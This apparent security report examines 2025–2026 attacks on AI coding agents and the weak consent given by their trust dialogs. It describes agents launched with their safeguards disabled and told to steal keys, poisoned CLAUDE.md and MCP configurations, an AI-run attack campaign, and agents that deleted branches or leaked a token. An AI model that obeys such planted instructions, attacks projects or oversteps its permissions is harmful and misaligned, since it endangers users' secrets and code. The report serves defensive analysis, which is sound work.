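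Other registries draw packages directly from code hosts, as most plugin catalogues do, and they have had similar trouble. Checkmarx, which sells code-scanning tools, found a way round GitHub's protection for old usernames that could have let attackers take over packages for Go, Swift and Packagist, the PHP registry. It counted more than 4,000 packages that would be at risk if someone found another. Go also keeps a public log of package fingerprints, which its installer checks by default. An attacker who takes over a Go package can't quietly alter a version already in the log, but can still publish a new one.

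npm and PyPI also support provenance records, which are signed statements of the repository and automated build that a package came from. The common plugin format has no equivalent. Signatures would help most with abandoned usernames, because someone who registers an author's old name doesn't get the author's signing key. An agent could notice the missing signature and hold back the update.

Signatures would do much less to stop the attackers on skills.sh, who published the skills themselves and could have signed every version. Provenance is similarly limited when an attacker takes over the real repository, because its build system will then produce a genuine record for malicious code. Someone still has to read the new version before agents install it, and automatic updates leave little time for that.

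## What attacks have happened outside the laboratory?

Between July 2025 and February 2026, attackers broke into three widely used programming tools, Amazon Q, Nx and Trivy, in much the same way. Each project had an automated server that processed changes proposed by strangers and held a key that gave access to alter the project. The attackers used a proposed change to steal the key, without having to deceive an AI model. AI agents were involved later, when the attackers used the stolen keys to send hostile material to users' computers.

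### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is Amazon's coding agent. Its Visual Studio Code extension had nearly one million installs, according to *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025). Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* traces the attack through GitHub's public logs.

On the morning of 13 July, someone using the name lkmanka58 posted an insulting complaint about Amazon on GitHub. That evening the same account added a file of instructions for an AI agent to the extension's repository. Twenty minutes later it changed the packaging script to include that file. The change took effect only when Amazon built a version for release, so ordinary tests would not have revealed it. Amazon released that version as 1.84.0 on 17 July.

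The tampered extension contained code to start Amazon's own agent on the user's computer, with every tool approved in advance, and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The code never ran, which *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, attributes to a syntax error. But 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the attacker wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and said the code could not really have wiped a computer. Either way, users were safe because of the attacker's mistake or restraint. The attacker could have used the same access to send them a working password stealer.

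The attacker got in through CodeBuild, Amazon's service for building and testing software. AWS (2025) explains that code in a proposed change could read the server's memory during testing and extract the token (a secret that works like a password) for the project's repository. The design fault was that a machine running strangers' code held a token that could alter the project. Amazon replaced the token, made CodeBuild's memory harder to read and advised customers not to build strangers' changes automatically.

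Amazon released version 1.85.0, which removed the malicious code, only about 31 hours after 1.84.0. Three people reviewed the change, which was unusual for the project and suggests that Amazon knew the problem was serious. But Amazon did not publish an advisory until the evening of 23 July, after 404 Media's story had appeared. iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* reports that Amazon first said the code had not affected users, and later acknowledged that it had reached their computers.

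Zenity's co-founder, Michael Bargury, told The Stack that no outsiders had seen the proposed change that extracted the token. He also thought the weakness had affected more than the two repositories Amazon named.

### Nx, August 2025

Six weeks later, attackers broke into Nx, a set of software-building tools installed about six million times a week, and used victims' own agents to help steal from them. *S1ngularity*, the project's own account by Strumpflohner, describes the break-in as follows.

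1. Nx had an automated check on the titles of proposed changes, which pasted each title into a command. The attacker proposed a change with commands in its title, and the server ran them.
2. The server's token could alter the whole project. GitHub had made such tokens read-only by default in February 2023, but only for new projects, and Nx was older.
3. The attacker used the token to replace a script in the publishing process and then started that process. The new script stole the token Nx used to publish on npm.
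4. On 26 August the attacker published malicious versions of several Nx packages.

The fix for the first step is the one that programmers use for databases, which is to pass the title separately as data.

When a developer installed one of the malicious versions, a script searched the computer for passwords and keys. It also looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and instructed any it found to search as well. Before doing so, it switched off the permission checks for at least Claude and Gemini. The script then uploaded what it had found to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

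The packages were available for four hours. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked. According to GitGuardian (2025), which sells tools for finding leaked passwords, the attackers returned on 28 August and used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. SecurityWeek reports that over 6,700 repositories were exposed, more than 700 of them from a single organisation. Some victims' computers also shut down when they opened a new terminal window, because the malware had altered their startup files.

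It is unclear how much of this the agents did. The script could search for secrets without them, and a stolen GitHub token was enough for the second phase. Wiz thinks that using AI made the malware more flexible and perhaps harder to detect, but also less reliable. The attackers tried at least three versions with different prompts. *s1ngularity* (Chou, 2025) reports that some agents refused and many complied, but it is a personal blog post and weak evidence for a success rate.

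npm removed the packages and cancelled Nx's tokens, and GitHub took the leaked repositories offline. Nx no longer keeps a publishing token that someone could steal, and a person now has to approve each release. The malicious versions had no signed provenance record, which told Nx that they had not come from its own build servers. But npm installed them anyway, because it treats provenance as optional.

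The project was broken into again nine months later. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, written for the security training organisation SANS, reports that attackers poisoned Nx Console, the project's editor extension, and that the editor's automatic updates delivered the poisoned version. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory covering both this attack and the theft of about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

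### ClawHub, early 2026

Anyone could publish a skill on ClawHub, so attackers didn't need to steal a key. In February 2026, large numbers of fake productivity skills appeared on the marketplace, where users looking for help with routine tasks could pick one. Often, the agent's only role was then to get a conventional program onto the user's computer.

Malicious skills still appeared on OpenClaw after it added scanning, and two publishers supplied most of those found in April. A simple fix could be to limit how many skills a new account may publish before a person has reviewed some of them.

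The counts of malicious listings don't show how often an agent refused or what anyone lost, so the harm could have been anything from trivial to very large.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign, February 2026

A GitHub account named hackerbot-claw attacked six open-source projects in 37 hours on 27 and 28 February. Its profile described it as an autonomous agent for security research, running on Claude Opus 4.5. The fullest account is Cohen's *Hackerbot-Claw* (2026), published by the security vendor Pillar Security. Cohen concludes that a person chose the targets and strategy, while a language model wrote and carried out the attacks. Some steps were too fast for a person typing, such as a first change made 11 seconds after the account copied a project. Other steps, such as a softer approach after a failure, looked more like human judgement.

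The worst damage was to Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. One of Trivy's automated checks ran on strangers' proposed changes with the project's own privileges. The check loaded one of its own components from the folder that held the strangers' code, despite a comment in the file that it never ran that code. The attacker supplied an altered component and stole a token that was valid across Aqua's whole organisation on GitHub. The fix is to withhold such tokens from any check that a stranger can start.

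In under 45 minutes, the attacker defaced the project's front page, deleted 97 releases and made the repository private, which permanently erased its roughly 32,000 stars. The stolen token also gave the attacker access to the keys for publishing editor extensions under Aqua's name.

With those keys, the attacker published a hostile version of Trivy's Visual Studio Code extension on Open VSX, a marketplace for editor extensions. Whenever a developer opened a project, the extension tried to start five coding agents in the background, with their permission checks switched off. It gave each agent a prompt of about 2,000 words that presented the task as a legal investigation. The prompt told the agent to collect keys and financial data and send them out through every channel it could find, including email and chat. A later version used a shorter prompt that told the agent to put its findings in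 a new repository in the developer's GitHub account.

Cohen found no public repositories of that kind. Nobody may have installed the later version, or the data may have gone elsewhere. Cohen writes that agents in permissive modes simply carry out such orders, but does not describe a case in which one did. The extension shows what the attacker planned, but there is little evidence that the plan worked.

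Both this extension and the Nx malware relied on an agent that any program on the computer could start with its safeguards turned off. A vendor could require a person to confirm turning them off, or let administrators forbid it through managed settings. Either measure would stop malware from using the agent this way, but malware already running with the user's privileges can search for keys itself.

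### The attack that Claude Code refused

Ninety minutes after the attack on Trivy, hackerbot-claw targeted ambient-code/platform, a project that used Claude Code to review proposed changes. The attacker proposed a change that replaced the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions to deface the front page, make unauthorised changes and post a fake approval. Claude Code recognised the attack within 82 seconds, did not follow the instructions and posted a warning. Twelve minutes later the attacker tried again, presenting the instructions as a policy on consistency, and Claude Code detected that attempt too.

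Cohen calls this the only defence in the campaign that stopped an attack at the moment of execution. It is good evidence that a model's refusal can protect a real project, but it comes from only two attempts on one project, and the first was crude. Agents in the Downloads-folder tests were much more likely to comply when the same kind of order came in a long, ordinary-looking document.

The project also took an unnecessary risk by having its reviewer load standing instructions from the change it was reviewing. A safer reviewer would load CLAUDE.md from the version the maintainers had already accepted and read the proposed version only as text to inspect, so the attack would fail even if the model was easy to fool.

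Aqua deleted the faulty check, removed the attacker's changes and published a clean release. The hostile extension was removed from Open VSX. Datadog, another target, released an emergency patch in under 13 hours. At awesome-go, a popular directory of software for the Go language, the attacker stole a token that could be used to alter the project and would have lasted about an hour. Cohen could not establish whether anyone used it.

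### When did the Miasma worm begin?

Miasma is a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It steals passwords and keys from a developer's computer, then uses any GitHub token among them to plant copies of itself in projects the developer can change. In mid-2026 it planted files that made several coding agents run it.

Published accounts of the Miasma worm give different dates, mainly because they describe different stages. The best evidence for the start is Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), which reports the company's completed investigation. A malicious Visual Studio Code extension had compromised a GitHub account. On 29 May an attacker used that account to put malicious code into Red Hat's packages and to alter configuration files so that they would infect other developers who opened the folders containing them. Help Net Security's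 *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* starts with the infected packages that appeared on npm on 1 June. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a wave that began on 3 June. Kurmi's *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (2026), published by the security vendor StepSecurity, covers the attack on Microsoft.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
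|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Attackers publish three malicious versions of Microsoft's durabletask package | Kurmi |
| 29 May | An attacker alters Red Hat's packages and configuration files | Red Hat |
| 1 June | The infected Red Hat packages appear on npm | Help Net Security |
| 3 June | The worm spreads into source repositories and 57 more npm packages | SafeDep |
| 5 June | 73 Microsoft repositories go offline | Kurmi |

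Miasma therefore dates from 29 May at the latest. The 19 May attack belongs to an earlier campaign by a group called TeamPCP. Miasma is a modified version of the group's own worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, which TeamPCP had published for anyone to use. Some sources treat the two as one worm and so give an earlier start date. Hartman warns that a copycat with no connection to TeamPCP could have made Miasma.

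The date of the Microsoft infection is less certain. Kurmi says the attacker altered the durabletask repository on 5 June, while SafeDep includes the repository in the wave it dates to 3 June. The attacker set the date on the change to March 2020, so that date doesn't show which account is right.

### What Miasma planted

An attacker used a real contributor's account to add five files to Microsoft's durabletask repository. The description mentioned a change to the program's code, but no code had changed. One file was the malware, and the other four were there to start it. Two were settings files with startup hooks, one for Claude Code and one for Gemini CLI. A third made Visual Studio Code run a task whenever someone opened the folder. The fourth was an instruction file that told Cursor to run the malware as a routine setup step, and it was the only one of the four that a model could have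 refused to act on.

SafeDep writes in one article that opening the folder was enough to run the malware, and in another that most of these tools show a trust prompt first. The second account is more accurate for someone new to the project, but a regular contributor who had trusted the folder months earlier might well have received no warning when the next update added the new files.

The worm spread quickly once it had a token. In one case it uploaded a developer's stolen secrets, began altering his repositories about 25 seconds later, and infected five of them within 49 seconds. GitHub suspended his account during the incident, so his wife had to post the warning to his users. SafeDep sensibly advises developers to treat an unexpected agent settings file in a proposed change as a sign of attack, but the worm wrote directly to these repositories, so there was no proposed change to review.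 A project can prevent this by requiring a second person to approve every change, including changes from its maintainers.

### Did Miasma infect 73 Microsoft projects?

OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* lists 73 of Microsoft's open-source repositories and shows that they went offline within 105 seconds, which suggests an automated shutdown. They included nearly all of one team's repositories and the documentation for Windows drivers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack compromised all 73, but that number is better evidence of how many repositories went offline than of how many were compromised. OpenSourceMalware called the connection with Miasma circumstantial.

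SafeDep searched GitHub for the planted files and found them in 123 repositories. It names two of Microsoft's, durabletask and a set of sample code for training language models, and both are among the 73 that went offline. The confirmed infections at Microsoft are therefore far fewer than 73, and the rest of the repositories may have gone offline as a precaution. However, SafeDep searched only each project's main branch, so it could have missed other infections.

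Microsoft's statements were vague. The notice on each page said GitHub's staff had disabled the repository for breaking the terms of service, and a Microsoft representative blamed "an internal management issue". The company later said it had removed some repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content". Toulas (2026), in *GitHub disables Microsoft repos pushing password-stealing malware*, reports that all the repositories were back by 9 June. Toulas also reports an unconfirmed suspicion that Microsoft had not fully cleaned up after the durabletask attack in May, which would explain how the attacker regained access.

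The most visible harm came from the shutdown of the repositories. One held a component that developers around the world used to deploy software on Microsoft's cloud, and their deployments failed when it became unavailable. Microsoft also notified "a small number of customers" who might have downloaded infected content, but it did not say how many or whether they had lost anything.

Red Hat removed 32 infected packages from npm, cancelled the stolen tokens and closed the incident on 17 June. It found no infected code in its products. Hartman points out that the packages had carried valid provenance records because the attacker had subverted the real build process.

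Someone later published Miasma's source code too. Dataminr, a threat intelligence company, says the code targets 15 coding agents and can write hooks and prompt injections into their files. If a developer replaces every stolen key but leaves those files in place, the new keys could be stolen the next time the agent starts.

### Undetected attacks and unpublished losses

These attackers were easy to notice. One publicly insulted Amazon, another defaced Trivy's front page, and the Nx and Miasma attackers put stolen secrets in public repositories with distinctive names. A careful thief would do none of this and would be harder to notice. The malicious file in the Downloads folder, for example, was discovered only because security software blocked the package it named.

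Researchers could count the Nx victims only because the stolen data was in public GitHub repositories, which they could search. They could not have counted victims if the data had been sent by email or chat, as the first Trivy prompt requested. The best record of an agent's actions is usually the transcript on the victim's computer, but Claude Code may have deleted it by the time a victim learns of an attack two months later. The victim may then have no way to tell whether the agent followed the attacker's instructions.

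Even when researchers know whose keys leaked, they rarely know what a thief did with them. A company has little reason to announce that someone used a stolen key to copy its customer database, unless the law requires it. Security vendors have the opposite incentive and tend to publicise how many people might have been affected. The 1,700 Nx users are a reasonable minimum for the number of people affected by one attack, but there is no comparable figure for the money lost in any of the five attacks.

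## Does clicking "I trust this folder" count as consent?

Vendors treat a yes to the trust dialog as acceptance of the project and everything in it. Anthropic turned down two security reports in 2026 on that ground. Some flaws in Claude Code let an attacker's program run before the user had answered the dialog, and nobody argues that users consented to that. Consent is harder to judge when the program starts just after the user clicks yes.

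Consent normally requires more than clicking a button. A patient who signs a form hasn't given informed consent if nobody explained the operation, its risks, or their right to refuse. For a coding agent, informed consent would mean that the user knows what will run and what it can access, and can refuse without giving up the agent.

### The TrustFall report

On 7 May 2026, Adversa AI published TrustFall, an attack that its researcher Rony Utevsky had worked out on Claude Code 2.1.129. The attack uses a project with two short configuration files. One defines an MCP server, which can be any program, and gives it a dull name such as "linter". The other, a settings file, approves the server in advance. When a developer downloads the project, starts Claude Code in its folder and presses Enter at the trust dialog, Claude Code starts the server before the developer has typed a request or the model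 has done anything.

The server runs outside any sandbox with the developer's privileges, and it can keep a connection open to the attacker while the session looks normal. A project's list of pre-approved tools gives the attacker a less direct route, because the model still has to call one of the tools.

After Anthropic declined the report, Adversa AI tried three other agents and found that they also started a project's servers once the user accepted the trust dialog. It concluded that this was a shared convention and that reporting it to each vendor separately no longer made sense. That conclusion is slightly too simple, since each vendor writes its own dialog and could have improved it. The dialogs differed as follows in May 2026.

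| Agent | Mentions MCP servers? | Lists the project's servers? | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Gemini CLI informs users best, because a careful user can see that a server is about to start and may wonder why a small project needs it. But the attacker chooses the server's name and can pick a harmless-sounding one like "linter", the term for a routine tool that checks code for mistakes. Cursor tells the user that servers exist but not which ones. In all four agents, a user who presses Enter without reading the prompt has agreed to it.

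Like Anthropic, Google and Cursor don't seem to treat this kind of problem as urgent. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post about a related report from the security firm OX Security, reports that Google called it a known issue with no fix planned soon. Cursor said the behaviour was by design, since the user must click to accept a change to the file that lists the servers.

### The warning Anthropic removed

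Claude Code's dialog used to come closer to informed consent. According to Adversa AI, before version 2.1 it included a warning that the project's MCP file could execute code. It also let the user trust everything, trust the folder with MCP servers switched off, or refuse.

In version 2.1 Anthropic replaced this with a more general question: "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" The dialog adds that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". It no longer mentions MCP servers or offers the middle choice. "Here" is probably the most misleading word, because an MCP server can read any file that the user can, including those in other folders.

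People are more likely to read a short question, and Anthropic may have thought the old warning was redundant because Claude Code has a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers. But losing the middle choice matters more than losing the warning. A developer who wants help reading a stranger's code has no reason to want the stranger's servers, and the old dialog let them refuse the servers and still get help with the code.

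Immersive Labs, a firm that sells cybersecurity training, slightly overstates the problem in *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) when it says that a user who doesn't accept currently can't use the tool. Anthropic's documentation describes how to block a named server, or start Claude Code so that it ignores the servers in a project's files. An expert can therefore use the tool without those servers, but a user has to know about these options before the dialog appears.

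Administrators can also refuse for everyone through managed settings. Alex Polyakov, Adversa's chief technology officer, says in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that he hasn't often seen companies configure these settings securely.

Claude Code showed a second warning, in red and with "No, exit" preselected, when a project's settings file asked for the mode that skips permission checks. It showed no such warning when a project approved its own MCP servers. Adversa AI argues that the servers needed the warning more, because a server runs at once, whereas the model still has to choose a harmful action when permission checks are skipped. Anthropic replied that the settings affect different parts of the product, and that an extra layer of defence on one doesn't mean a boundary is missing on the other.

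The reply contains a reason the two could differ, but no reason to give the user less warning about the more immediate danger. The contrast is greater now that Anthropic has stopped project files from starting a session in the permissive mode.

### What Claude Code asks now

TrustFall's victim never saw the separate approval prompt for MCP servers. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code lists a project's servers, it ignores approvals stored in the project's shared settings file until the user trusts the folder. This implies that it accepts those approvals afterwards, which may explain why the prompt never appeared. A hostile project that includes its own approval could still avoid the prompt this way, as one did in May.

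Immersive Labs' account, from August, is harder to reconcile with the documentation. In its test, the hostile branch contained an MCP file with no accompanying approval, and the server started as soon as the user opened Claude Code. The tester may have approved all of that project's servers earlier, or the versions may differ. Anthropic defended the behaviour in its reply to the firm and did not mention a separate prompt.

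It is unclear whether Anthropic has reworded the trust dialog since May. Its release notes for 30 October to 10 November 2026 record no change to the dialog's text, but they do list new checks around it. One of the code review commands now checks for trust before it runs Git. If a user adds a second folder to a session, Claude Code waits for that folder's own trust dialog before it registers any plugin catalogues from there. A user can also no longer approve a recently blocked action if the terminal is too small to show all of it, which slightly improves informed consent.

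Anthropic had earlier made a similar fix for plugins. Several ways of loading an outside plugin had let a project's settings enable it without the user explicitly agreeing to install it, and Anthropic corrected them. Users are now asked separately about plugins from outside the project, so Anthropic evidently accepts that trusting a folder shouldn't count as agreeing to everything that comes later.

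### Runs in which nobody clicks

Anthropic states that Claude Code loads a project's MCP servers without prompting the user in headless runs and most cloud sessions. A newer rule denies unapproved tool calls in headless runs, but it may not prevent this, because starting a server is not a tool call.

The risk is greatest when a team has Claude Code review changes that strangers propose. Anthropic's official add-on for this, Claude Code Action, runs on GitHub's servers. Tenable (2026), another security vendor, reported to Anthropic on 12 February that the add-on loaded the stranger's version of the project and automatically approved all its MCP servers. An attacker could propose a change containing a malicious server and, once a person or an automated trigger started the review, collect the secrets available to that run.

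Anthropic treated this as a vulnerability. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47751*, version 1.0.74 fixed it by restoring the configuration files from the branch the change would be merged into before Claude Code starts. (Tenable lists the fixed version as 1.0.78.) The agent still reviews the stranger's changes but takes its configuration from files the maintainers have already accepted.

Adversa AI described the same attack in its May report and demonstrated it on a test project, where the server sent out the run's secrets within seconds. Adversa may have used a version of the add-on from before the fix. The fix covers only Anthropic's add-on, so a team that uses its own script to start Claude Code on a stranger's changes still gets no dialog and has to exclude the project's servers itself.

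No user consented in these runs, so calling this a vulnerability is consistent with Anthropic's view that a click is what authorises a project's configuration. At most, the person who set up the automation agreed to have changes reviewed, not to run any server that a stranger includes in a change.

### The case for Anthropic's boundary

Anthropic considers the trust dialog the security boundary for everything in a project's configuration. If a program runs before the user accepts, Anthropic regards that as a flaw and fixes it. Once the user has accepted, the project's servers and settings may take effect. Adversa AI says it doesn't dispute where Anthropic has set this boundary.

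There is a good argument for drawing it there. Developers usually open a project to run it. They install its packages, build it and run its tests, and each step can execute code that the project's author wrote. If a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a hostile project, the test could steal the same keys that the MCP server could. Someone who really trusts the author loses little by letting the server start too, and a warning about one route might make people feel falsely safe about the others.

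The wording of the question also gives users a fairly plain hint of the risk, because it asks whether they created the project or trust it. For code that a stranger sent an hour ago, the truthful answer is no, and a user who answers yes has ignored that hint.

However, people often open a project because they haven't yet decided whether to trust it. Agents are good at explaining unfamiliar code, so starting one is a natural way to find out what a project does. Adversa objects that such a user takes "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code inside it, and doesn't realise that a program will start at once and access files outside the folder. This objection seems right, because the argument that hostile tests are just as dangerous applies only to people who mean to run the tests, whereas TrustFall affects people who only wanted to read the code.

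Anthropic's position becomes harder to defend as more time passes after the user trusts a folder. In an example from Immersive Labs, a maintainer reasonably trusted their own project months ago. A stranger now proposes a bug fix, and the maintainer switches to the stranger's branch and opens Claude Code to review it. The branch contains a new MCP server, which starts without a new trust dialog. Anthropic told Immersive Labs that this was "working as designed", because trust in a folder covers anything the user later loads into it, including other branches. It pointed out that Visual Studio Code follows the same rule.

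The firm answers that opening a file in an editor doesn't execute it, while opening an agent can. But Visual Studio Code also runs tasks from trusted projects, which the Miasma worm exploited, and this weakens the distinction. Anthropic's own fix for Claude Code Action is a better answer. A maintainer doesn't choose to run a configuration file that arrives with a stranger's change, whether on GitHub's servers or on their own laptop. Yet the company now ignores such files on GitHub's servers and runs them on the laptop, relying on a click the maintainer made before the files existed.

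Immersive Labs suggests that Claude Code should record a fingerprint of each configuration file when the user grants trust. If a file later changed, the agent would name it and ask the user to trust it again. Codex already does something like this for hooks. The firm admits that people would click through some of the extra prompts.

### How people answer repeated prompts

SecurityWeek compares the trust dialog to Chrome's security warning, which it says "almost everyone almost always" allows, but research on browsers has found that people heed many warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's. For warnings about malware and phishing, the share was a quarter or less in both browsers. Akhawe and Felt concluded that a warning's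 design can make a large difference to whether people heed it.

Coding agents ask for permission far more often than browsers do. Their prompts concern individual actions, such as running a command, and a user may see dozens in a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, Anthropic put the acceptance rate at 97%.

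A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 99 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99% of all requests. Anthropic contrasts the 97% approval rate with the 39% rejection rate for plans that Claude Code proposes, and takes the difference as a sign that people look harder at plans. That may be true, but rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a different one, so users may reject plans they consider safe.

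Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command didn't run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

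The study probably understates somewhat how careful people are. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. Some of the decline over a session could also be a selection effect, if the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic published the result to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. Still, even if real users caught three times as many such commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

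Users' settings also suggest that they find permission prompts a nuisance. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Researchers, including Adversa AI, have also found approval prompts that showed something other than what the agent then did, so even an attentive user could not have answered them properly.

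Unlike these prompts, the trust dialog appears once per folder rather than fifty times in an afternoon. Adversa AI says that developers click through such dialogs dozens of times a week, but gives no data. Someone who works on the same few projects might see one only every month or so. Fatigue therefore explains approval of the trust dialog less well than it explains the 5%. It also explains the early part of Anthropic's experiment less well, because more than four in five testers approved a dangerous command written out in front of them when they had seen only a few prompts.

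Anthropic's security team relies on a click as consent to a whole configuration, while its product team reports that many clicks are reflexive. This weakens the security team's position, but it also weakens the case for a longer dialog. If most people approve a dangerous command that they can see in full, a list of server names is unlikely to stop many of them.

Adversa makes three proposals for Claude Code:

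- Stop the files in a project from approving that project's own MCP servers.
- Ask about MCP servers in a separate dialog, with refusal preselected.
- Require approval for each new server by name.

The first looks most promising because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. The second would at least make a careless press of Enter harmless. The third gives a careful user useful information, but it would also add more prompts.

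### What a click can show

Clicking "I trust this folder" shows that someone wanted to work in that folder. In Claude Code's version of the dialog, it also shows that they answered yes when asked whether the project was theirs or one they trusted. The click carries some weight because the dialog gives a careful person a chance to stop, and a user who said yes while knowing nothing about the project's author took a risk that the wording suggested.

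Clicking "I trust this folder" doesn't show that the user knew a program would start, because the dialogs Adversa tested in Claude Code and Copilot CLI didn't indicate that one would. In Gemini CLI, the user could at least read the servers' names before clicking. The click is also weak evidence that the user agreed to a file somebody adds months later. Depending on the law, a court might still treat the click as binding, whatever the user understood.

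A click on "I trust this folder" is a fair basis for letting the agent read and edit the project, but a weak one for starting a stranger's program with access to the whole machine. Anthropic's engineers have described a similar mistake in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier determines whether the user has authorised an action. In an early test, the classifier let through 17% of the real cases in which Claude Code had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but accepted "approval-shaped evidence", such as a request to clean up a proposed change, without checking whether the user had agreed to everything the action would do.

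## What should an agent be allowed to do without asking?

Users approve nearly every request an agent makes. Their safety therefore depends heavily on what the agent can do without asking, and on how much damage can result from a request they approve carelessly. Vendors decide much of this when they choose the default settings.

### The defaults in 2026

The table compares four agents using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI (*Agent approvals & security*), Cursor (*Run Modes*) and Microsoft (*Manage approvals and permissions*). The dates refer to the documentation. The row on MCP servers also uses Adversa AI's tests in May. The file access shown for Copilot's command-line version comes from GitHub.

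| | Claude Code (24 November 2026) | Codex (June 2026) | Cursor (24 November 2026) | Copilot in VS Code (18 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mode | Auto mode | Asks at the edge of the sandbox | Auto-review (recommended) | Manual |
| Reading files | Free in the project; asks at the first read elsewhere | Free in the project | Free across the computer | Command-line version: project and temporary folders |
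| Editing files | Free in the project, except protected files | Free in the project, except Git and agent settings | Free in the project; may ask elsewhere | Asks unless a rule or saved approval applies |
| Running commands | A second model reviews most | Free in the sandbox; asks to leave it | Free in the sandbox; a second model reviews the rest | Common read-only commands are free; asks about others |
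| Network access | A second model reviews; read-only requests normally pass | Off; asks | Commands can reach a list of approved sites | Asks about each new site |
| Starting a project's MCP servers | Asks, but not in headless runs | Starts them in a trusted project | Asks; command-line version started them on trust in May | Command-line version started them on trust in May |
| Updating plugins | Automatic | Automatic | No default given | Automatic updates available |

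CoCalc, which reproduces Microsoft's changelog, is the source for Copilot's plugin updates.

None of the four is strictest on every row. Codex cuts off the network but starts a trusted project's servers. Cursor asks about servers, but it lets the agent read files anywhere on the computer and leaves its trust dialog off by default. Copilot asks most often, but its sandbox is still a preview feature, and sessions that work in a separate copy of the project always run every action without confirmation.

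Some vendors are moving away from having agents ask for permission. Cursor withdrew its "Ask Every Time" mode for new users in May 2026, and Anthropic has since made auto mode the starting mode on every plan. By contrast, OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), from September, recommends the mode that asks for approval for most tasks, and desktop app users must enable the looser modes in settings before they can choose them.

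### Too many questions or too few

Users who tire of approval prompts can usually turn them off, and they often remove more protection than necessary. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that pre-approved shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program to run, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports the same habit among OpenAI's staff. One settings file always allowed Codex to start an unrestricted copy of itself.

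An agent that asks for permission too rarely can do harm even without an attacker. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a computing cluster.

A sandbox avoids much of this conflict, because an agent can work freely where it can do little damage. OpenAI illustrates this with a sample of 10,000 Codex actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user who approved actions by hand, but a reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Many of the 9,280 would presumably have needed approval without a sandbox, so the sandbox may well prevent more interruptions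 than the reviewer does.

### A second model as reviewer

Codex's Auto-review and Claude Code's auto mode both use a separate model to decide whether an action can proceed. Claude Code's classifier works in two stages. A quick filter first allows or blocks the action, leaning toward blocking. If the filter blocks it, the model evaluates the action again, this time reasoning before it answers. In Anthropic's tests, adding the second stage reduced the share of its employees' ordinary actions that were blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overreach that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

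The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, so an attacker's text in them cannot reach it directly.

Published error rates vary widely. Most come from the vendors, but the highest comes from an outside stress test summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

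| Actions the reviewer should have blocked | Agent | Source | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases of overreach | Claude Code | Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data thefts | Claude Code | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands | Claude Code | Anthropic | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research | Claude Code | Anthropic | 12%, then 7% after improvements |
| Artificial cases of overreach | Codex | Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% |
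| Artificial prompt injections | Codex | Trębacz and colleagues | 0.7% |
| 142 actions beyond the agent's authority | Claude Code | BestHub | 81% |

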